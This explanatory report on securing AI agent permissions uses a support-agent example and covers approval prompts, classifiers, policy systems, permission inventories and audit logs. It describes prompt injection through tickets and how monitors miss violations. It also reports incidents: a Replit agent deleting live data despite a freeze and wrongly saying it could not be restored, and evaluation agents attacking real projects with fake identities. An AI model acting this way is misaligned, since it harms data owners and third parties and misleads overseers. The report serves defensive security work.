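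The support agent faces a similar case when a ticket tricks it into looking up another customer. A conventional prompt might ask only whether to send the reply on ticket 4513. Following the design by Hossain and colleagues, the prompt would contain:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| The original instruction | "Answer the customer's question about their own order." |
| The exact action | `send_email` to the address on ticket 4513, with the full text of the reply |
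| The consequence | The reply would send this customer an address and order history from another customer's record. |
| The evidence | Links to the ticket and to the `read_customer` call that opened the other record |

These facts should come from a log of the agent's calls, because a manipulated agent could describe its action misleadingly. benbrandt's July 2026 proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to the programs that display their work, partly addresses this. A request to run a command could include a structured part, which would have to give the exact command and the folder where it would run. Because that part is optional, an agent could still send a prompt with little more than a title.

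A line based on consequences also depends on software that traces where each piece of data came from. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it blocked actions automatically instead of informing a person, the share of attacks that took effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. If the software detects that an action breaks a rule, blocking it is safer than asking a person. Saha requires this in AADP, so an employee never sees a request whose arguments already violate policy.

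### Predicting what a person would decide

Wu and colleagues tested whether a model could learn people's permission choices well enough to answer for them. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant, and later excluded two for invalid responses. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with a tool, such as passport details with a travel-booking service. They could always allow the sharing, allow it but be asked again, refuse it but be asked again, or never allow it. In five questions, the assistant requested some data that it didn't need.

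The prediction system gives a language model the person's earlier answers, along with details such as age range and attitude to privacy. It also gives the model suggestions from collaborative filtering, which uses the choices of people with similar histories. Wu and colleagues tested the system on 7,563 decisions from 181 participants.

The system predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly. It wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that participants had refused, and wrongly refused 14.8% of those they had allowed. Participants had allowed 5,244 of the requests, so always answering "yes" would have been correct 69.3% of the time. Without any of a person's earlier answers, the system was correct 66.9% of the time. With history from one to four earlier queries, this rose to 77.7%.

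Accuracy rises to 94.4% if the system answers only when it is confident, but then it covers just 25.9% of requests and a person has to answer the rest. The system also did poorly on some of the most sensitive data, refusing 87.5% of the requests for payment details that participants had been willing to share.

The test probably makes the task look easier than it is. Wu and colleagues counted only "always" and "never" answers, which participants gave less than half the time, and so left out the presumably harder cases where people wanted to be asked again. A correct prediction can also repeat a person's mistake. When participants believed that unnecessary data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A model trained on approvals given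 out of fatigue would learn to predict those too.

The method suits a personal assistant because the person whose choices it predicts also owns the data. It is a poor fit for refunds. Wu and colleagues studied only data sharing and note that other actions need separate treatment, and an employee's tendency to approve goodwill payments doesn't make those payments company policy.

Anthropic's classifier, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, instead judges whether the user's instructions authorised the action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool results, which may contain planted instructions, or the agent's own explanations, which might be persuasive. A quick filter flags suspicious actions, and the model then reasons about those at more length.

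In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In the later study with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised the danger but mistook a loosely related remark for consent. When one user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the code's history. It might likewise take "sort this customer out" as permission for a $90 goodwill payment.

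A wrong denial usually leads to just one retry, because the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Writing a policy for each task

A language model can also do its part before the agent starts work, by writing a policy for the task. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe such a system, built at Google. The model that writes the policy receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an instruction planted in an email has no way to influence it. Software then checks every call against the policy. If an employee writes "Refund the lamp on ticket 4512", the policy might be:

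```
search_tickets(ticket_id="4512")@ticket
  . read_customer(customer_id=PREDICATE(wrote_ticket))@customer
  . issue_refund(order_id=PREDICATE(is_lamp_order),
                 amount_usd=PREDICATE(is_price_paid))
```

The dots set the order of the calls, and `@` saves a call's result under a name. Each `PREDICATE` refers to a short Python function that the model writes along with the policy. For example, `is_price_paid` could compare the refund with the price in the saved customer record. The policy contains a single `issue_refund`, so the agent can't pay twice, whereas the Cedar rule would allow a second refund for the same lamp.

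Tiffany and colleagues tested security by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent, then checking whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, while a plain list of permitted tools ruled out 83–87%. Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, was harder because the attacks used tools that the task itself needed. Sapien's policies ruled out 62–85% of those attacks, and the list ruled out 22–35%.

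Sapien slightly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. On AgentDojo, the agent completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than an unrestricted agent. On Toolathlon, it completed 43 of 80 runs across four models, compared with 45 without restrictions.

Most of the attacks that remained possible changed the content of a file or message, which is hard to check with code. Sapien can use another model for a narrow check, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, but the security test assumed that an attacker could fool that model.

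Wrong denials happened mainly because the policy writer guessed at unseen data. In one task, the policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". On AgentDojo, the agent went on to make a permitted call after only 17 of 54 denials. Writing the policy took an average of 43 to 100 seconds per task, which is acceptable for an emailed ticket but slow for live chat.

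The bigger difficulty for customer support is that Sapien depends on a trustworthy request. If an employee tells the agent to "do what ticket 4512 asks" instead of "refund the lamp on ticket 4512", whoever wrote the ticket decides what the agent should do. Sapien can write part of a policy after the agent has read a document the user pointed to, but an attacker who wrote that document would then influence the policy. Tiffany and colleagues count such cases as successful attacks. They also note that fixed policies suit single-purpose agents, and the support agent is close to being one.

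*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how to handle policies that change during a task. A language model proposes each change, and a logic solver checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one didn't. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, while any expansion needs approval. On AgentDojo, 6% of changes were expansions, so a person would see few approval requests.

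Even with every expansion approved automatically, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent kept completing its tasks. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. These figures aren't directly comparable with Sapien's, because the agent in Progent's test could resist some attacks on its own.

A company can also give Progent fixed rules that take priority over each task's policy. The support company should write its limit as "forbid refunds above $100". If it wrote "allow refunds up to $100", Progent would allow any such refund without checking the task's policy, so that policy couldn't restrict refunds to the lamp.

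### Choosing a method for each action

The harm from a wrong decision depends mostly on the action. If the engine wrongly allows a refund within both limits, the company loses at most $100, and at most $1,000 in a day. If it wrongly denies one, a customer waits and an employee must step in. Sending one customer's records to another can't be undone, and the spending limits don't reduce the harm. The company should therefore tolerate more wrong denials for email than for refunds.

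By a rough calculation, asking an employee to review an $80 refund saves money if more than about one refund in 220 is wrong. With the best prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, reviewers took about 33 seconds per decision and caught about 76% of the unsafe requests. At $30 an hour, each decision costs 28 cents. If employees caught only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, more than about one refund in 40 would have to be wrong. The calculation leaves out legitimate refunds that employees refuse by mistake, and reviewers using that prompt refused 17 of 120 legitimate requests.

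For the support agent, this suggests the following division:

| Action | Who or what decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search tickets | Fixed rule | The agent does this on every ticket, and a search changes nothing. |
| Open the record of the ticket's author | Fixed rule | Software can compare the two identities. |
| Refund up to $100 with an approved return | Fixed rule with a reservation | The limits cap the loss, and the company can look up the return. |
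| Make a goodwill payment | Employee | The decision depends on judgement, and such payments should be rare. |
| Send an ordinary reply | Fixed rule for the address, with a classifier checking the text | The address is easy to check, but the wording isn't. |
| Send a reply containing another customer's data | Fixed rule that blocks it | The company already knows the answer. |

The table omits predictions of an employee's preferences and policies for each task because the company can state most of its rules in advance. A general assistant that does tasks as different as booking travel and paying invoices would gain more from a policy for each task. It could then use predicted preferences to decide routine questions about sharing the user's own data, as long as it still asked when it was unsure.

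The company also needs records to find out whether the division works. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, found that only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Without a log, a security team that sees employees approving 97% of goodwill payments can't tell whether the payments were justified or the employees were approving them without reading the prompts.

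## Establishing what the agent can actually reach

A policy engine controls only the calls that pass through it. If the support agent can get at customer records some other way, the rules for `read_customer` don't apply there. So before a security team judges the controls, it has to find out everything the agent can do. The work has four steps:

1. Inventory the agent, including its owner, tools, credentials, data and outward destinations.
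2. List the actions its task requires.
3. Trace every path from the agent to each system and record what each path allows.
4. Compare what the paths allow with what the task requires.

The team should base the list in step 2 on the task. If the team starts from the access the agent already has, every existing permission will tend to look necessary.

### The inventory

OpenAI's guide recommends recording each agent's accountable owner and business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. For the support agent, the entry might look like this:

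| Item | Support agent |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer support |
| Purpose | Answer tickets and refund orders |
| Where it runs | A container on the company's servers, using a model hosted by an outside provider |
| Tools | `search_tickets`, `read_customer`, `issue_refund`, `send_email`, and the harness's built-in function for running code |
| Credentials | One token each for the ticket system, the customer database, the payments server and the email server |
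| Data | Tickets, customers' contact details, order histories |
| Outward destinations | Customers' email addresses, the payment processor, the model provider |

Two of these entries are easy to miss. The company connected four tools, but its harness came with a fifth function that nobody turned off. The model provider is also a destination, because a harness on the company's own servers may still send prompts, retrieved text and tool results to a model hosted elsewhere. Every customer record the agent opens can leave the company's network before the agent sends any email.

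Where the agent runs affects what the team can inspect. If an outside platform runs it, that platform has to protect the credentials it stores, but OpenAI leaves limiting and checking the access the company grants to the company itself. In some deployments, a remote harness calls tools inside the company's network, so the team has to trace paths through both environments.

For each credential, the inventory should state what it permits, which may be much more than the company uses it for.

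### Calculating effective permissions

The company keeps its customer records in a CRM (customer relationship management) system. To answer a ticket, the agent needs to read a customer's details and list that customer's orders. The CRM token permits 11 operations because the developer who created it chose a standard role for support staff. A gateway between the agent and the CRM exposes only the two operations the agent needs.

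Recording only these two permissions would miss another way the agent can reach the CRM. The harness keeps the token in an environment variable, and the container can connect to the CRM without going through the gateway, so code that the agent runs in the container can use the token to call the CRM directly.

| CRM operations | Number | Needed for the task | Through the gateway | Directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
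| Read a customer's details, list a customer's orders | 2 | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Search all customers, read internal notes, export the customer list | 3 | No | Blocked | Allowed |
| Create, change, merge or delete customers, change orders, add notes | 6 | No | Blocked | Allowed |

On any one path, the agent can perform an operation only if the credential grants it and the controls on that path let it through. The agent can choose among its paths, so its effective permissions are the union of what they all allow:

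```
effective = (granted₁ ∩ allowed₁) ∪ (granted₂ ∩ allowed₂) ∪ ...
excess    = effective − required
```

Here `granted₁` is the set of operations that the credential on path 1 permits, and `allowed₁` is the set that the controls on path 1 let through. ∩ gives the operations found in both sets, and ∪ combines sets, counting each operation once.

The agent's token grants 11 operations. Controls on the gateway allow only two of them, but the direct path has no controls, so the agent can reach all 11. The task requires only two, so nine are unnecessary.

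The team can now test possible fixes on paper:

| Change | Gateway path | Direct path | Effective | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Add stricter checks at the gateway | 2 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Replace the token with a read-only one | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Limit the token to the two operations | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Block the container's direct connection to the CRM | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

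Stricter gateway checks do not limit what an agent can reach if it can bypass the gateway. A read-only token prevents deletions, but the agent could still use it to export the whole customer list.

The last two rows have the same count but give different protection. Suppose the gateway also checks that the record belongs to the ticket's author, and the company has 40,000 customers. For one ticket, the agent should be able to perform two operations on one customer. With the narrower token and the direct path still open, it could perform those two operations on all 40,000. The excess is zero if the team counts operations, and 79,998 if it counts each operation on each customer separately. Counting operations is a useful first pass, but the team should repeat the count with records, amounts or recipients wherever the controls depend on them.

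Blocking the direct connection solves that problem, but the token still grants 11 operations. If someone later misconfigures the gateway, or copies the token to another machine that can reach the CRM, the other nine become available again. The company should therefore also narrow the token's permissions. It could also have the gateway hold the token and attach it to approved calls, so that the container has no token to use on a direct connection.

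The comparison can also reveal an operation that the task requires but no path allows. If the gateway left out the order list, for example, the agent couldn't check what a customer had bought. A team under pressure might fix this by giving the agent a staff login. OpenAI warns more generally that controls that obstruct legitimate work can lead people to use less governed alternatives.

### Finding the paths

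Network diagrams usually leave out paths that nobody designed. To find these, the team can start from the runtime (the environment in which the agent's software executes) and work outwards. It should look for credentials in environment variables, configuration files and saved logins, and check which addresses the runtime can contact. A function that runs arbitrary code or controls a browser deserves particular attention because it can use any credential or connection it can reach. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a command shell with unrestricted outgoing network access, a combination that can bypass higher-level controls.

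An agent may gain access through credentials in the data it can read. For example, an engineer may have pasted an administrator's password into a ticket that the agent can find with `search_tickets`. If the agent can connect to the system that accepts the password, the team has to add everything the administrator is allowed to do there to the list of what the agent can reach. That access may expose more credentials, so the team has to repeat the calculation until it finds no new access.

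An agent can also change data indirectly, through programs that act on what it writes. Suppose the company lets the agent edit a shared spreadsheet of address corrections, and a nightly job copies the corrections into the CRM. The agent can then change customers' addresses in the CRM even though its own token doesn't permit it. The team should count this as an operation the agent can perform and record the delay, which gives somebody a chance to catch a bad correction before the job runs.

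Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, says the usual chain runs from a person or system through an application, an agent, the program that runs it and a tool to the affected resource. Authority should narrow at each step and never silently expand, which the team can check at every link. In the spreadsheet example, the nightly job fails this check because it has more authority over the CRM than the agent that supplies its input.

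### How much harm the agent could do

The company can't judge the risk from an excess of nine operations alone, since adding a note and deleting a customer each count as one. OpenAI proposes assessing a deployment by three measures. The reachable surface is everything the agent can read, change or contact. The effective blast radius, or simply blast radius, is the harm that enforced controls don't prevent. The maximum completed effect is the worst result the agent can bring about before it needs another independent decision.

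For the support agent, closing the direct path to the CRM and blocking unapproved network addresses changes all three:

| Measure | With the direct path and network open | With both closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | All tickets, 11 operations on every customer, refunds, email, any internet address | All tickets, the details and orders of the ticket's author, refunds, email to the address on the ticket |
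| Effective blast radius | Loss or disclosure of the customer database, as well as the harm in the next column | Wrong refunds of up to $1,000 a day, wrong or misleading replies, disclosure of text from other customers' tickets |
| Maximum completed effect | Deletion or publication of every customer record | $1,000 in wrong refunds in a day, or one damaging email |

The right-hand column assumes that the company enforces both refund limits and the email rule. Requiring an approved return would further reduce the loss from refunds. The agent can still reach other customers' tickets because `search_tickets` searches all of them. The company may not have considered this when it restricted `read_customer`.

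Blast radius and maximum completed effect can diverge over time. If nobody reviews the refunds, a manipulated agent could pay out $30,000 in a 30-day month without exceeding the $1,000 daily limit. The blast radius includes that full loss. The maximum completed effect stays at $1,000 if an employee has to reopen the budget each morning, but rises to $30,000 if the budget resets automatically.

The definition leaves some room for argument over what counts as an independent decision. A policy engine checks each refund separately, so a supplier might report a maximum of $100. But the engine will approve ten $100 refunds in a row if each one meets the rule, without checking whether the agent is behaving sensibly. The $1,000 total is therefore more useful to a security team.

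Approval steps reduce the most an agent can do on its own, but they leave much of what it can reach unchanged. OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve each reply, the agent can't disclose a sensitive record by email without that approval. But it can still read the record, and the approval step doesn't prevent it from disclosing the record through another permitted path.

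Suppose a planted instruction leads the support agent to open another customer's record while the direct path is still available. An employee notices the stranger's address in the draft reply and doesn't send the reply. By then, the harness has passed the record to the model provider and may have saved a copy in its logs. The record also stays in the model's context, and code running in the container could send it to an outside address without an approval prompt. Reducing this risk requires limiting what the agent can read as well as what it can send. The gateway's check on the ticket's author limits what the agent can read, provided the agent can't bypass the gateway.

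A company with dozens of agents can use these measures to decide which to examine first. An agent that reads public documentation and drafts internal notes can wait, but one that can delete customer records without further approval should not be deployed until somebody has removed that ability or shown why the task needs it.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted live business data belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry community SaaStr. Lemkin had spent nine days building an application by describing what it should do and letting the agent write the code. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

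To develop the application, the agent needed a database it could safely change. But Replit used a single database for development and live data, and the agent had direct access to it. SaaStr admits it had never imagined that the development and live databases were the same. An inventory of which database each connection led to would have exposed the problem before the agent changed anything.

Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, repeating the instruction eleven times in capital letters. An instruction doesn't remove any allowed operations in the calculation above, so the agent had the same effective permissions during the freeze as before it. SaaStr says users had no way to enforce a freeze on Replit at the time.

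The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it manually (Fortune, 2025). A security team shouldn't rely on an agent's own description of what it can reach or undo, because that description is model output and can be wrong.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". He announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database that Replit manages. For most applications, the agent can still read live data through a read-only copy.

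That removes the agent's direct path to deleting live data but leaves an indirect one. The agent can still delete tables and columns in the development database, and publishing the application applies those structural changes to the live database. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval before applying them. Because deleting live data this way requires a separate decision from the user, it no longer counts towards the agent's maximum completed effect. It still belongs in the blast radius, because the user might approve a harmful change by mistake.

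Credentials can also remain in place after a platform changes its architecture. Under Replit's older system, copying an application also copied its database connection, so the original and the copy used the same database. Replit shut down those shared databases on June 8, 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's data disappeared. In its documentation, Replit also tells users to check their stored secrets for connections to other databases. If one of those connections leads to live data outside Replit and the agent can use it, the restriction on Replit's own production database won't protect that data.

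### The AI Security Institute's evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In July 2026, it asked agents to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

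In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on people's vigilance, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

No agent escaped the sandbox that separated it from AISI's other systems. AISI had allowed internet access mainly so that agents could download tools. OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models, explains that the agents had authority to attack only the simulated networks. The task listed the networks in scope and several systems that were not, but it included no explicit rules for how the agents could use the open internet.

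| | What the agents could reach |
|---|---|
| Intended target | The simulated networks |
| Access the task was meant to need | The simulated networks and sites from which to download tools |
| Access they had | The simulated networks and the public internet |

Clearer instructions might have helped, but they wouldn't have changed the last row. A network connection opened for downloads can also carry messages, account registrations and proposed code changes. A list of approved sites could also be too broad. The attempt on the open-source project took place on GitHub, where developers download software and submit changes to it. Approving the whole site would have permitted both, so the control would have to distinguish downloads from submissions.

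The numbers don't measure how often this would happen in an ordinary company. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and some runs had a faulty task description that made the challenge look impossible by the intended route. The runs also weren't independent, since later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The rate differed greatly between the two models involved. It happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

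AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and concedes that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. What an agent could reach had stayed the same, but the harm it could do with that access had grown. The support company could face the same problem if it switched to a stronger model, even with the same tokens and tools.

AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on July 28, three days after the first of these actions, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Nothing was monitoring the evaluation itself. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. The institute was ready to resume most evaluation work around the start of October. In a later analysis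 of the models' behaviour, AISI (2026) wrote that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

Bhushan calls the AISI case an authority failure, in which an agent uses access it already has to go beyond its task. In a containment failure, the agent defeats a security control to gain more access. Calculating effective permissions is best at exposing the risk of an authority failure, because the excess access exists before the agent runs. It can miss the risk of a containment failure, since the team has to assume that each control works.

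The inventory can also be wrong if the team takes its facts from documentation. OpenAI describes another evaluation from the same summer, run by the security company Irregular, in which the models were supposed to have no internet access and were told so in their instructions. A configuration mistake had left the connection open. The fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. An inventory based on the evaluation's design would have listed no external destinations, but one attempt to contact an outside address from the test environment would have revealed the open connection.

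## Examining who controls the permissions

Someone can change each of the limits described so far. A person who can edit the refund rule can raise the maximum from $100 to $10,000 without changing the agent. The security team therefore has to find out who can edit the rules and whether anyone else would notice a change.

In August 2026 ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and risk managers, published four questions to ask before an agent goes live. The first is whether the company can trace the full delegation chain, meaning every agent, tool and credential between a person's request and its result. The second is which tools the agent can invoke. ISACA wants a registry that records each approved tool's owner, approved version, business need, side effects, the data it can reach and the date of its next review. The support agent would need five entries, including one for the function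 in its harness that runs code.

ISACA's third question is whether the company monitors what the agent does with its access, as well as what access it has. In ISACA's example, an agent with permission to draft ticket replies also pulls purchase histories, cross-references billing and checks complaint logs. Its credentials allow all of this, but nobody approved it. To notice this, a reviewer has to compare the logs with a written list of what the task requires. The reviewer may also find that the agent hasn't used a permission for months, in which case the company can probably remove it.

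The last question is whether every production agent has a basic governance record, which should cover the agent's owner, purpose, tools, permitted and prohibited actions, logging, exception handling and retirement plan. None of the four questions covers who can edit the rules, or whether that person can also approve the edit.

### Owners, editors and approvers

| Question | Acceptable evidence | Answer that should stop the review |
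|---|---|---|
| Who owns the agent? | A named manager who has accepted the role, and a deputy | "The AI team", the supplier, or someone who has left the company |
| Who can edit the tool metadata and policies? | A list of accounts with write access, exported from each system, and a recent change showing its author and reviewer | "Only the platform team", with no list, or a list that includes the agent's own account |
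| Who approves exceptions? | The record of a past exception, with the requester, approver, reason and an end date that software applies | Managers agree exceptions in chat, or exceptions never expire |
| Who can revoke access? | The people on duty at any hour, and a dated record of how long a revocation took | Only the supplier's help desk, or nobody knows |
| Can one account do several of these things? | A setting that prevents authors from approving their own changes | One administrator can edit a rule, approve it and delete the record |

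Zorz (2026) interviews Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*. Nandakumara proposes that the business leader who approved the agent's use should own the outcome, while the chief information security officer (CISO) should own the guardrails, including what the agent can access and how quickly someone can stop it. At the support company, the head of customer support would answer for a month of unjustified goodwill payments, and the CISO for a $5,000 refund that got past the limit. Nandakumara warns that if nobody else is named as the owner of business decisions, the security team owns them by default.

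Editing rights are harder to establish because several systems may affect one rule. Suppose the company keeps its refund rule in a code repository that requires a second person to review each change, but six administrators can also edit the rule in the policy engine's console without review. The repository's settings would look fine to an auditor, even though any of the six could bypass them. As with effective permissions, the reviewer has to check every way someone could change the rule.

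People who can't edit a permission rule may still control its result. If the engine skips approval for tools labelled read-only, a developer who can change a tool's label can remove an approval step. If the refund rule requires an approved return, anyone who can mark a return as approved can unlock a refund. An agent with that ability could satisfy the rule by itself. The reviewer should list the facts each rule depends on and find out who can change them.

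Exceptions tend to stay in place after the reason for them has passed. During a December sale, the head of support might ask to raise the $100 limit to $300 to clear a backlog. OpenAI prefers time-limited grants to permanent increases in authority, so the approval should set a date on which the policy engine restores the $100 limit. If it only says "review in January," somebody has to remember to do the review. Nandakumara says that companies put off restricting a new agent until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes."

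To revoke an agent's permissions, the person on duty at the support company needs to be able to both stop the harness and withdraw its tokens. OpenAI points out that ending a task might not invalidate a token another service already holds, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already underway. In a survey of 600 CISOs by the security company Trellix, detecting and responding to risks from agents took 15 hours on average (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*). If the refund budget reset during those 15 hours, a manipulated support agent could pay out $2,000.

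### When one person can make and approve a change

Separation of duties means no single person can both make a sensitive change and approve it. For the support agent, the payments developer could propose a higher refund limit, but a security engineer would have to approve it. The developer would then need an accomplice or a careless reviewer to raise the limit improperly.

Stopping the agent doesn't need the same protection. A mistaken stop delays some tickets, so any support employee on duty should be able to stop the agent. Restarting is riskier, because the problem that led to the stop may still be present. The company could require the owner and the security team to agree before the agent resumes.

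A company with three engineers may not have enough people for this. It could instead send an automatic notice of every policy change to someone who can't edit policies, such as the finance director. That wouldn't prevent a bad change, but it would make one harder to hide.

When reviewers count the people who control a permission, they should treat an agent's changes as its user's changes. Suppose the payments developer uses a coding agent that proposes raising the limit, and the developer approves the proposal. The repository shows two identities, but the agent was working for the developer, so one person made both decisions. If the agent runs under the developer's own account, the repository shows only the developer's identity. NIST warns that an agent with local user credentials can impersonate the user.

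An agent might also obtain an approver's password by asking for it. MCP has a feature called elicitation for requesting more information from a person during a task. Despite the protocol's warning against using it for sensitive information, NIST notes that someone may use it to request credentials.

*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 26% of respondents to Illumio's survey were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions without supervision. Automatic revocation can be a sensible precaution, but an agent that can grant access to itself, or to another agent that will carry out its requests, has no dependable limits.

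### From the employee to the payment

Suppose the company moves refunds to a second agent. Priya, a support employee, tells the support agent to settle ticket 4512, about the broken lamp. The support agent delegates the $80 payment to the refund agent, which is a sub-agent because it works for another agent. The refund agent calls `issue_refund`, and the payments server pays through the outside payment processor.

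| Link | What the log must record | What the company can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Priya to support agent | Her login, her instruction, the time and a task number | Whether the request came from her or from text planted in a ticket |
| Support agent to refund agent | Both agents' identities, the task number, the permission passed on and its expiry | Why the refund agent acted |
| Refund agent to payments server | The tool and its version, the arguments, the policy version, the decision and any approval | Whether the rule allowed the refund or no component checked it |
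| Payments server to payment processor | The processor's transaction number and the result, with the task number | Which task led to the payment |

An entry for the third link, with the result added, could look like this:

```json
{
  "task": "ticket-4512",
  "initiated_by": "employee:priya",
  "delegated_by": "agent:support",
  "actor": "agent:refunds",
  "tool": "issue_refund@2.3",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "A-881", "amount_usd": 80 },
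  "permission": "refund up to 80 USD on ticket-4512",
  "policy_version": "2026-11-18",
  "decision": "permit",
  "approval": null,
  "result": "processor-transaction-90731"
}
```

Investigators need the policy version because the company may have changed the rule by the time they look. They also need the transaction number because the payments server uses its own key with the processor, so the processor's records identify only the server for every refund, not Priya or either agent.

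Delegation to a sub-agent can break Bhushan's rule that authority should never silently expand along the chain. If the refund agent's own credential allows $500 refunds, the support agent can get around its $100 limit by delegating. To prevent this, the payments server has to apply the permission passed down for the task instead of the refund agent's own. A reviewer can check this by listing the permissions at each link side by side.

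Ordinary OAuth delegation covers one program acting for one user. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* explains that identity, accountability and scope can fragment when agent A delegates to agent B, which invokes agent C, and recommends an explicit policy for chained actions. Token exchange can carry the delegation chain in each new token, but a company has to configure its services to pass on and record that information.

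One task may also have several principals, as Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes. If the refund agent pays a batch of refunds for three employees, each payment needs its own entry, because a single entry for the batch won't show who requested which refund.

ISACA suggests choosing one completed workflow and tracing it back to the original human request. The reviewer should choose the case and start from the payment processor's records instead of the agent's log, because the processor's records can reveal refunds missing from the log. A missing entry might mean that the agent has another path to the payment system. If the agent works overnight without an employee, the trail should end at the schedule that started it and the person who approved that schedule.

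The log is weak evidence if the agent can alter it. When a harness writes its log inside the agent's container, any code the agent runs can reach the file. The company should send entries to a separate store where neither the agent nor the people who edit its policies can change or delete them. The gateway and payments server should also keep their own records, so that a reviewer can compare them with the log.

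Booth and colleagues ask how agents could log both their actions and their intent in a tamper-proof way. They also ask how to achieve non-repudiation, which requires evidence strong enough that a person can't plausibly deny authorising an action. A protected log can show that Priya's account approved the refund, but not that she read the prompt. Intent is harder to record. The company can keep the agent's explanation as a clue, but Priya's instruction and the exact arguments are better evidence.

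More logging can create a privacy problem. OpenAI recommends keeping the references and decision data needed to review an action while removing sensitive content where possible. For `read_customer`, the log can hold the customer's number and the ticket that justified opening the record, but leave out the address.

The chain can also start outside the company, with a customer's own agent. Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots, classified most of the agent sessions it observed as legitimate. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports that in 97.7% of those sessions, the agent gave no verified information about its identity or the person it was acting for. A support company that accepts refund claims from such agents can log the customer account they used, but it often can't log which agent made the claim.

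### Agents that a provider runs

The support company could buy a hosted agent instead of running its own. OpenAI distinguishes enterprise-managed agents, which run on infrastructure the enterprise controls, from platform-managed agents, where a provider operates the platform and the harness. With a platform-managed agent, the support company still decides who may use the agent, what data the agent may access and when the agent needs approval, but it can no longer inspect all the software that applies those decisions.

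| Control | If the company runs the agent | If a provider runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the agent and which tools are connected | The company can inspect it | The company can inspect the settings, but not the code that applies them |
| What the company's tokens permit | The company can inspect it | The company can inspect it at its own authorization server |
| Refund limits in the payments server | The company can inspect them | The company can inspect them if it still runs that server |
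| Log of the agent's actions | The company can inspect it | The company can compare it with its own servers' logs and must rely on the provider for the rest |
| Storage of the agent's credentials | The company can inspect it | Provider's evidence |
| Separation from other customers, and access by the provider's staff | Provider's evidence for the hosted model only | Provider's evidence |
| Changes to the harness | The company can inspect them | Provider's evidence |
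| Handling of prompts by the model provider | Provider's evidence | Provider's evidence |

The company should therefore enforce its most important limits in systems it controls. If its payments server rejects refunds above $100, the limit holds even if the provider's platform has a fault. OpenAI notes that a gateway managed by the customer doesn't become the provider's responsibility just because a remote agent sends the request.

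The same applies to revocation. The company can withdraw its tokens itself at its own authorization server, but may need the provider's help to stop a task already running. The reviewer should ask which setting or emergency contact to use for this, and who at the company may use it.

OpenAI recommends finding out what evidence the provider can supply for everything the provider controls, and suggests requesting threat models and past security audits when a new supplier joins. A threat model for the hosted support agent should describe how an instruction in a ticket could lead to a payment and which control would stop it. If the document covers only attacks on the provider's login page, the provider probably hasn't analysed the agent.

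### What certificates and questionnaires leave open

Providers often respond to such requests with a certificate or an audit report. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that an organisation has a system for managing information security, and an ISO 42001 certificate does the same for managing AI. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a provider's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six or twelve months.

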